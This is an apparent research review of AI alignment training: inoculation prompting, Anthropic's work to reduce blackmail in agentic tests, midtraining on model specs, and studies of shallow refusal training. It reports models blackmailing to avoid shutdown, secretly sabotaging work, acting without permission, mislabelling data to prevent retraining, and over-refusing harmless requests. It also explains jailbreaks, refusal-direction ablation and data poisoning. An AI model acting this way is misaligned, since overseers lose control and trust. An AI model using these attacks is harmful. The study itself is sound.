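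Betley's guess about intent came some eight months before the two papers on inoculation, and Tan's group showed that the classroom control works as a kind of inoculation. The guess did lead to the method, but the step was small because the control was already very close to it. The persona features seem to have contributed little. Tan's group set out to teach a model one trait without another, and Wichers's group wanted to cope with faulty training signals. The theory that first motivated part of the Wichers project was probably wrong. Still, few people would ask a model to misbehave during training unless they had some idea why it might help. The automated researchers in the previous section, which mostly settled on one standard training method for each fault, might have been slow to find this one.

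Researchers have tested the explanation more thoroughly than is usual for a safety method, with placebos, newly taught associations and predictions about which instructions would work. I would put it this way if forced to a verdict:

 less surprise accounts for part of the effect, attachment to the training prompt accounts for another part, and nobody can yet say how large each part is. The alignment-pretraining test is the best evidence that the first part is real.

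Inoculated models mostly behaved well on a broad range of questions unlike the training data. Their failures clustered around prompts that the model represents as similar to its training context. Standard safety tests are a poor guide to these failures because they rarely resemble the bad data. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that models will fail on inputs unlike their training data. The method's success gave researchers no reason to look for such failures, but the explanation did. If the instruction absorbs the trait, the trait may still appear on prompts similar to the instruction, and Tan's group looked for it there in their first paper.

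The benefit to capabilities looks modest, although nobody has measured it. Inoculation lets developers learn from data they would otherwise have to filter or rewrite, and Wichers's model got better at programming by training only on examples of cheating. That is worth money to any company with messy data. But safety benefited at least as early, since the same experiments also reduced cheating, and Anthropic adopted the method to prevent misalignment. Attackers may have gained more from the later work. Clarke's results imply that someone could plant examples that look harmless when a developer tests them alone and become dangerous only when mixed with clean data. Developers need the same knowledge to defend themselves, and they now have to test the whole mixture.

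## Training on reasons: how Anthropic diagnosed and reduced blackmail by its models

Researchers understanding why a training method works is different from a model learning, from its training data, why an action is right or wrong. Either can happen without the other. A developer could find by trial and error that training on reasons helps, and researchers could fully understand a method that involves no reasons. Anthropic attempted both when it set out to stop its Claude models from blackmailing people in tests. Its researchers formed a hypothesis about what caused the blackmail, and they ended up training Claude on explanations of good conduct. The training worked, but its success is only weak evidence for the hypothesis.

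### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic published experiments in which a model works as an email agent at a fictional company. In the best-known one, the model learns from the company's email that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The designers removed most of the harmless options, for example by making other decision-makers unavailable. Many models then threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic called this agentic misalignment, meaning harmful acts that a model takes on its own to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic found some of it in models from every major developer it tested, according to the original report, which *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic knew of no such case outside experiments.

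Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive up to 96 per cent of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's account of its later work to reduce the behaviour. Models that resorted to blackmail often recognised what they were doing. One wrote that using the affair was an ethical grey area, then went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from serving its assigned goal.

### Three possible causes

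*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the longer technical account, considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless might have accidentally rewarded it. Bad habits might have carried over from other training, such as training for coding. Or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI.

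Anthropic concluded that gaps in its safety training were largely responsible for the blackmail. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for an email agent, which can take actions. On this account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Much of the pretraining text about AI was science fiction in which the AI behaves badly.

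In a scenario that gives the model a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the prompt named the AI Claude than when it used a randomly chosen name. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to the Claude character, and the model partly lost that behaviour when playing another character. But it still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

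If the safety rewards used in reinforcement learning had encouraged blackmail, more training on them should have made it more common. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its training, focused on alignment data, on a smaller Haiku-class model. Agentic misalignment fell slightly and levelled off early. This is evidence against faulty safety rewards, and it is what one would expect if the training encouraged the right behaviour but didn't cover the situation being tested.

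The same run mostly left out training for other skills, so it provides little evidence about the effects of that training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, provides some relevant evidence. OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. During reinforcement learning, the model's scores improved on a range of chat-based alignment tests, with the sole exception of blackmail. This is a reason not to dismiss skills training as a contributor to what happened to Claude, though a single model from another company can't settle the question.

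Kutasov's team tested the gap hypothesis most directly by changing what the model expects of AIs and leaving everything else alone. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, or training on model-written articles or stories that resemble pretraining text. Researchers had already used this method to plant made-up facts in models. The team trained a model that had only been through pretraining on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. None of the stories was written to target blackmail or the other tests. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had not been trained on the stories.

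So a model's general expectations about AI affect what it does in these tests. This doesn't show that those expectations caused the original problem, because changing them could reduce the problem even if it had a different cause.

### Refusals were not enough

For most of their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used honeypots, which are test scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. They averaged the results from three kinds: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs. Anthropic had finished pretraining the model before publishing the blackmail test, so the pretraining data could not have included the published account of it.

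The team first tried training on near-copies of the test. They had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, collected a model's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it declined the opportunity to misbehave. Training on these only reduced the rate to 15 per cent. Selecting responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was also a poor judge of such situations.

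They then changed how they produced the responses, adding an instruction to the system prompt during generation and removing it before training. The most successful instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, and work openly within established rules. In the resulting responses, the model still refused, but it also discussed the ethics of the situation. Training on these responses brought the rate down to about 3 per cent.

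| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Tokens | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also discuss ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

An experiment with the opposite instruction fits the reasoning behind inoculation prompting. Training on well-behaved responses reduced misalignment more when the responses followed the prompt "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals", presumably because good behaviour is more surprising after such a prompt.

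### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the dataset in the last row of the table, the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma, instead of facing one itself and having to act. Usually the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, but suggests automating the steps that are easy to reverse, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid.

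These conversations involve no blackmail, no threat to the AI and no actions by it, but 3 million tokens of them matched the result from 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of behaviour. In the shorter account, Anthropic says that training on prompts very similar to the test didn't improve this wider assessment. A developer who trains on the test can therefore get a good score from a model that is not much safer, and can no longer use the test to detect the problem.

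Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the synthetic honeypots and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model trained with the newer methods. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reasons matter more than actions. Their ablations support a slightly different claim, that the benefit of the advice data depended mostly on the final rewrite. To make the data, Claude drafted a scenario, revised the prompt, answered it under an instruction to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Skipping the prompt revision made little difference (the rate was 2 per cent), but skipping the final rewrite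 raised the rate to 19 per cent, almost as high as with no extra training.

That is a strong result, but rewriting an answer can change its recommendation, tone and attention to detail as well as its reasons. The original answers also came from a model told to follow the constitution, and similar instructions had been enough to make the honeypot data effective. The safest interpretation is that the quality of the answers matters a great deal and that good reasons are probably a large part of quality. Isolating the effect of the reasons would require comparing answers of equal length that give the same advice with and without an explanation.

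The "reasoning" that the model learned to produce was an explanation addressed to the user. The team switched off extended thinking, the private working that a model can write before it answers, in all of these datasets. In the blackmail test, the retrained model listed five options, including threatening the executive, and concluded that it should accept a shutdown that the company had properly approved.

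### From advice to documents and stories

The team guessed that the advice data worked by teaching ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. If so, teaching the whole constitution should work too. They also expected this because a model with a detailed picture of Claude's character might take on the whole character when fine-tuning demonstrates only a few of its traits.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore had Claude write blog posts, academic papers, podcast transcripts and other documents that discuss the constitution or fit a world in which it exists. They also tried putting the same content into chats in which Claude answers a user's questions about its values. Models learned the facts better from the documents, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suspect that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims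 may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

Training on a corpus of more than 300 million tokens, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60 per cent to 25 per cent. A large set with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65 to 19 per cent. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested. These rates are higher than those for the advice data because they come from the blackmail test alone and from models that received only generic chat training afterwards.

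The team wrote about 12,000 of the stories to show an AI with good mental health, which sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. They reasoned that models learn about characters mostly from human psychology. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team acknowledges that the psychology may not have been responsible, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

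A model might also memorise a constitution without being guided by it. The team's experimental models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less, which suggests that some of the content had influenced their behaviour. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the training had not fully made the model adopt Claude's character as its own.

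To see whether the gains would last, the team prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and the other three were first trained on constitutional documents. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the versions that started out better stayed ahead. However, this was an easy test, because the reinforcement learning used only environments that target harmlessness, which push the model in the same direction as the documents.

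The team also changed the reinforcement learning by taking ordinary chats containing harmful requests, adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed, and varying the system prompts. Scores on the honeypots then improved somewhat faster. This is roughly what one would predict if the original fault was a lack of safety training in settings with tools, and the change did not involve teaching reasons. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios at OpenAI produced broad improvements, which extended beyond the subjects used in training. Explanatory documents are therefore not the only way to make good behaviour generalise.

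### Two lessons from the same cheese

If the gap hypothesis is right, a related problem should appear whenever a developer trains on demonstrations. A set of examples is usually consistent with several lessons, so something other than the examples has to determine which one the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in a more controlled way in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model spec is a developer's document setting out how a model should behave, such as Claude's constitution. Midtraining comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. They train the model on synthetic documents about the spec during midtraining, and only then on demonstrations.

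In their simplest experiment, the researchers prepared chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Either a liking for affordable things or an attachment to America could explain these preferences, so the researchers wrote one spec for each explanation. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

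After training, the affordability model favored cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the America model gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. Both models were trained on the same chats, so only the documents can explain why their values differed.

Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of why this works. Let A be the preference for affordable things, B the preference for American things, and D the cheese data:

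P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

If A and B predict the cheese data equally well, the first fraction on the right equals 1. Adding more cheese chats then leaves the odds unchanged, so the outcome depends on the model's earlier leaning, which midtraining changes. This is only an analogy, but it also helps explain a less encouraging result described below.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. Their spec addressed fear of termination and the idea that ends justify means, and drew partly on Buddhist writing about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations, while the tests put the model in charge of a company's email. With midtraining followed by training on the demonstrations, misalignment fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Misalignment was much higher with either stage alone.

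Their strongest baseline was part of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written policy before it answers. It reached 48 per cent on Qwen2.5-32B and 14 per cent on Qwen3-32B. The midtrained models did better even when they were trained on demonstrations without written reasoning. This could matter for oversight, because developers who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of trouble would prefer not to train that reasoning to look good.

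Midtraining's advantage shrank as the amount of fine-tuning grew. The researchers kept midtraining at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach a given result. On Qwen3-32B, however, enough demonstrations with written reasoning worked about as well without midtraining, and both approaches scored near zero. The test can't show any remaining difference between scores that low, so it is unclear whether midtraining still helps a developer who can do a lot of training on written reasoning.

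### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues also used midtraining to compare specs. They wrote three versions built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. The training data for all three had the same number of tokens.

Adding explanations and adding subrules both reduced misalignment, which is evidence against the view that only understanding generalises. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5-32B, explanations cut the rate of such reasoning from 20 to 2 per cent, while subrules cut it to 12 per cent. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6 per cent to zero with explanations and to 2 per cent with subrules. A model that has learned what a rule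 is for seems less likely to misapply it, though a long enough rulebook can provide part of the same benefit.

### How little data it takes to undo the lesson

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining under less favourable conditions in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. After midtraining, they trained the models on 8,192 examples in which, much as in the cheese chats, both motives lead to the same choice.

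When the two motives later conflicted, a large model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time. That rate fell to 13 per cent when the researchers replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2 per cent, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. Similarly, a few examples favouring the charter reduced profit-seeking in the other model from 92 to 46 per cent.

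Bayesian reasoning makes this less surprising. The ambiguous examples contain no evidence about which motive is right, so a few clear ones can determine the answer. Suppose that midtraining made the charter a million times more likely than profit to be the real motive, and that each conflicting example is nine times more likely if the motive is profit. Seven such examples would make profit the more likely motive. Midtraining therefore helps when later training is ambiguous, but offers little protection when later training favors the wrong motive. Kutasov and colleagues similarly don't expect their own methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

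The corrupted model still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change. The same thing happened when Baines and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning. The effect of the charter documents, compared with a control model, shrank from 34 to 8 per cent. In a version that wrote out its reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then sent the cheapest crew.

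The researchers also tested rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later demonstrations. Midtraining raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in one model and from 26 to 37 per cent in another. The effect was even smaller when the documents described the rules without showing anyone applying them. This is a problem if a written constitution is meant to guide a model in situations its trainers never demonstrated.

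It is less clear that the study refutes the case for reasons. The charter consists mostly of procedures, such as giving the voyage to the crew with the fewest runs this year and breaking ties by days since each crew's last run. Nobody could work out the order of the tie-breaks from a general principle. The documents gave the dispatchers the aim of applying the charter exactly, which is closer to Li's spec with rules alone than to the one with explanations. Most of the results also come from a single training run each, and frontier companies may have better training methods.

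### What a model reads about AI

The gap hypothesis includes a broader claim, that models behave badly partly because their pretraining text describes AIs behaving badly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this claim in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They measured misalignment with thousands of short scenarios, each offering one good and one bad action.

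A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents, lowered this to 31 per cent. Adding stories and articles about well-behaved AIs, equal to about 1 per cent of the training tokens, lowered it to 9 per cent. These documents were written around the test scenarios, so a second set of questions without matching documents is more informative. On that set, the rate fell from 40 to 6 per cent. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate slightly on the first set, to 51 per cent, and had no effect on the second.

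The benefit persisted after further training. Both models went through the same fine-tuning and preference training, and were tested with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model whose pretraining included the positive documents chose badly in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining preserved most of the effect. But the documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

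After the same post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the ordinary model, which is odd if models simply imitate the AIs in their training documents. OpenAI got similarly puzzling results when it midtrained the o4-mini-sized model on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents. On questions like Tice's, the documents had the expected effects. On broader chat tests, documents about good and bad AIs mostly produced similar scores, and both produced scores at least as high as without the documents. On tests with tools and longer tasks, neither kind made a significant difference on average. Blackmail was a partial exception, since the model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better.

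OpenAI suggests that the documents may work by making alignment more salient to the model, so that it learns the right behaviour more easily in later training. This is a serious alternative to the explanation based on characters and expectations, and it would also account for some of Anthropic's results. Repeating Anthropic's story experiment with an equal number of stories about villainous AIs could help distinguish the two explanations. If salience is the reason, these stories should help too, at least after further training. Anthropic's documents described a character in much more detail than Tice's did, so the two sets may work for different reasons.

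### Models that recognise the test, and new failures

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic, but the score means less than it once did because models have become good at recognising such tests. When Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, it chose not to report full results on these scenarios because the model so often remarked that they looked like tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes internal features of that model that represent fake or suspicious content and grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model talked less about being tested and in some cases behaved worse. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in later work by Anthropic, suppressing them raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from zero to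 about 7 per cent.

Seven per cent is still far below Opus 4's rate. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of only two released models that Anthropic trained directly on scenarios resembling the test, so the finding is stronger evidence of the risks of doing that than of any problem with the later training on advice and documents.

Lynch and colleagues mainly looked for new failures. They wrote fictional deployments and ran them with Petri, a tool in which one model plays the people and systems around another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model did so secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 openly interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 was an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic that had published a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter, it helped a frightened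 junior employee raise the issue with outside researchers.

The most carefully controlled of these experiments tested for false labels. A model had to label whether the AI in a transcript had followed its operator's instructions. In every transcript, the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so "non-compliant" was the correct answer. When the prompt said that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly in 74.4 per cent of cases. When the prompt said the label would have the opposite effect, it answered wrongly in 3.3 per cent. A stricter definition greatly reduced the false labels, and several Claude models then declined to give any label, which Anthropic's constitution permits.

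In these failures, the models acted on a moral judgement, often a defensible one, without authority or by deception, whereas in the blackmail cases they were trying to save themselves. The study can't show whether training models to reason about ethics caused these failures. The researchers picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, and they refined the scenarios against particular models, so the rates don't allow a fair comparison between companies. It would be much better to run the labelling test on otherwise identical models trained with and without the advice data.

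Real incidents have been harder to diagnose than the blackmail. Several Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic found a pattern of biased reasoning and recklessness. Adding more alignment environments to training reduced the biased reasoning, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for it.

### How much the diagnosis contributed

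The method came partly from the diagnosis. Training on near-copies of the test required no theory, and Kutasov and colleagues say that trying many variants of their datasets was among the most important parts of the work. Their ideas about causes influenced the later steps more. The gap hypothesis suggested stories about AIs in general, and their guess about why advice worked led to the documents on the constitution.

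An automated search might have found some of this, but only if it optimized the right measure. The advice data and the large set of near-copies scored about the same on the honeypots. If a search had used that score alone, its only basis for choosing the advice data would have been its smaller size. The researchers preferred the advice data because they expected data unlike the test to produce a more general improvement, and the wider assessment confirmed this.

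The explanation is still incomplete. The changed names, the stories and the cheese experiment could each have contradicted it, but none did. However, Kutasov's team says that several findings lack a full mechanistic explanation, including why documents work better than chats and why reinforcement learning improved the model's recall of the constitution but not its open-ended answers. The evidence is almost entirely behavioural. OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment went further by strengthening and weakening persona features inside the model. A similar experiment could show whether the documents change the model's default character or just make ethical questions more noticeable to it.

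The training generalised from advice in a chat to restraint in an email agent, which is further than most safety methods have managed. But the researchers already had that kind of situation in mind, while the false labels and open interference came from situations they had not yet considered.

The measured effects on capabilities are small and, where present, negative. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, alignment pretraining lowered the average score on seven standard benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points, though some of that could be chance, since each model was trained only once. OpenAI found no significant differences on tests of science and programming. Reducing blackmail makes an agent easier to sell but doesn't make it better at its tasks.

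The technique of training on documents is more likely to spill over to capabilities than the lesson is. Baines's team also used documents to teach models an invented version of Python, and a developer could teach real technical knowledge the same way. The method also doesn't depend on the values being good. Li's two specs were equally effective at giving a model different preferences from the same data, and a company or government could write a spec for whatever loyalties it wanted. Someone trying to undo the training would learn most from the 164 examples that overturned the charter, but those examples are also the best warning to developers about what to look for in their own data.

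## Refusal training: what its shallowness explained, and who could use the finding

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning them on example refusals and then using preference training to favor refusals over harmful answers. This works well when someone asks directly for something harmful. By early 2024, however, researchers had published several ways around it that seemed to have little in common, such as adding odd strings of characters to a prompt or fine-tuning the model for a few more steps. Two papers from June 2024 offered explanations, one based on the probabilities of a model's words and the other on its internal activity.

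### Mostly the opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base models they came from, which had no safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them, and measured how differently the chat model and the base model predicted each token of those answers. Their measure was the KL divergence:

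D = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here v runs over every possible next token, p(v) is its probability in the chat model, and q(v) is its probability in the base model. D is zero when the two models agree. D was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer had started, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

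The refusals were also formulaic. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Gemma with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time. When the base models had to start their answers with similar words, they looked almost as safe as the chat models. Base Llama normally gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but only to 2.1 per cent when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Refusals in ordinary text rarely turn into compliance, so a model needs no safety training to continue one. Safety training can therefore succeed on the usual tests by changing only the first few words of an answer.

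Nothing in the training discourages this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. Reinforcement learning scores answers the model itself produces, so if the model always opens with a refusal, there are no harmful openings to penalise.

This explained why such different attacks worked, since each gets the model past its opening words or changes them. It also suggested why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. Ten training steps on summarisation data raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent, and more than 600 steps raised it only to 25.5 per cent. Chat models usually begin with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which the summaries lacked, so the first tokens caused unusually large updates. Qi and colleagues suspect that these updates disrupted the refusal openings too.

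### Teaching a model to recover

The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) × π(h₂…hₙ | x, h₁)

The first factor is the probability that the answer starts with the harmful answer's first token, and the second is the probability of the rest given that start. Training can bring the product close to zero by reducing the first factor while leaving the second near one. Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the second factor too.

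They built training examples in which the answer begins with part of a harmful response and then abruptly switches to a refusal. The training minimises

α E[ −log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ) ] + (1 − α) E[ −log π(y | z) ]

where r is the refusal, h₁…hₖ are the first k tokens of the harmful response, z is a harmless request, y is the chat model's original answer to it, and E is an average over the data. The second term keeps ordinary answers from changing, and α, set to 0.2, balances the two. In half of the refusal examples k is zero, which is ordinary refusal training. In the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100.

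With only 256 harmful requests, this made Llama-2-7B-Chat much more robust. When an answer already contained five harmful tokens, the rate at which the model continued harmfully fell from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent. With forty tokens, it fell from 57.0 to 4.5 per cent. The model also became more robust to attacks that were not in the training data. On one set of requests, the success rate of an automated search for prompt endings that defeat the model fell from 65.6 to 19.0 per cent. The model's win rate on a benchmark of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid much of the improvement, and the model then gave harmful answers 55.2 per cent of the time.

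### Protecting the first five tokens

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. For this situation, Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that limits how far the early tokens can move:

L = −E[ Σₜ (2/βₜ) log σ( βₜ log( π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ) ) ) ]

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the customer's training answer. Given the request and the earlier tokens, π(yₜ) is that token's probability in the model being trained, and π₀(yₜ) is its probability in the original chat model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at position t.

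The gradient shows how this works. It equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by a weight

wₜ = 2 / (1 + ρᵝ)

where ρ = π(yₜ)/π₀(yₜ) and the exponent β is βₜ. At the start ρ is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. Suppose it has since made a token ten times as likely as before. With β = 2, the weight is down to 0.02 and training has almost stopped pushing. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.89. The researchers used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all the others.

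They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Their ablation separates the two changes:

| How the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful answers after training on harmful examples | Harmful answers after training on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.9% | 23.4% |
| Standard with a gradual start | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| Constrained | 29.1% | 23.1% |
| Constrained with a gradual start | 4.6% | 3.2% |

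The constraint was essential against harmful data. For the harmless summaries, the gradual start alone gave nearly all of the benefit, and a developer could have found that by trial and error.

A further test supports the focus on early tokens. A weak constraint on every token left the rate after harmful training at 86.2 per cent. A strong constraint on every token cut it to 0.5 per cent, but the model then learned less from harmless data. The loss was modest for database queries and larger for summaries. After training on maths problems, accuracy was 2.1 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent after standard training and 37.4 per cent with the uneven constraint, which is stronger on early tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) refines the idea by constraining the tokens that carry the refusal more strongly than the rest, wherever they occur.

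### Why the training stops early

Qi and colleagues showed that refusal training was shallow and guessed at the reasons. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derived one reason from the gradient. As with inoculation prompting, training pushes on a token in proportion to how surprising it is. Once an answer begins "I cannot", even a base model can easily predict the rest of the refusal, so training on the later tokens changes it little. If the base model gives every late token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the model's scores can change with its weights.

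In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the late tokens had average probabilities of around 0.5, well above those of the first few positions but far from the near-certainty in the proof. At 0.5, the bound is too loose to rule out a gradient of ordinary size. The argument probably describes a real tendency without predicting its size. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) instead attributes the same pattern to early tokens affecting the prediction of every later token and so receiving training signal from all of them.

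Lyu and colleagues also found that depth is only part of the problem. A short harmful passage can divert an answer even after a long refusal, because the model tends to continue whatever came last. They conclude that training should teach recovery at any point in an answer. Their first version of such training helped against these diversions and performed competitively against several common attacks.

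Other researchers have made refusals deeper by changing the order or format of training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a staged version of DPO and measured how strongly the model suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Average suppression between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version, and the model also resisted harmful openings better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it replies, which moves much of the effect of safety training from the refusal's first words to the assessment. Such methods can build on the model's internal signs of harmful content, which *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing it.

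### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They recorded each model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction in the model's activity, and they used separate instructions to choose the most effective version of it.

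When they then suppressed the direction, the models answered many of 100 harmful requests that they would normally have refused. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Scores on knowledge and maths tests barely changed, although the models became slightly less truthful on one benchmark. The researchers present their result as proof that such a direction exists, and say the direction may represent something like harm or danger rather than refusal.

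The two explanations are compatible. A chat model that answers immediately has to determine whether to refuse before its first word, so a small change at that point can control the whole response.

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four of these models 1,946 prompts, sampling up to five chains of reasoning per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers varied much less when they followed the same reasoning, so the decision whether to refuse was not complete before the reasoning began. In a small Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether the model refused, which looks like the same shallowness, now at the start of the reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually. Suppressing a refusal direction worked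 less reliably than in ordinary chat models and typically reduced performance on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on a varied set of new requests and found no single direction that controlled refusal. The best candidate reversed 4 per cent of refusals while leaving the answers coherent. The effect is weaker than the earlier study suggests, perhaps because the 2026 paper excluded incoherent answers.

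Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification, even in ordinary chat models. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes families of directions that can each control refusal. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, which explains how a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply.

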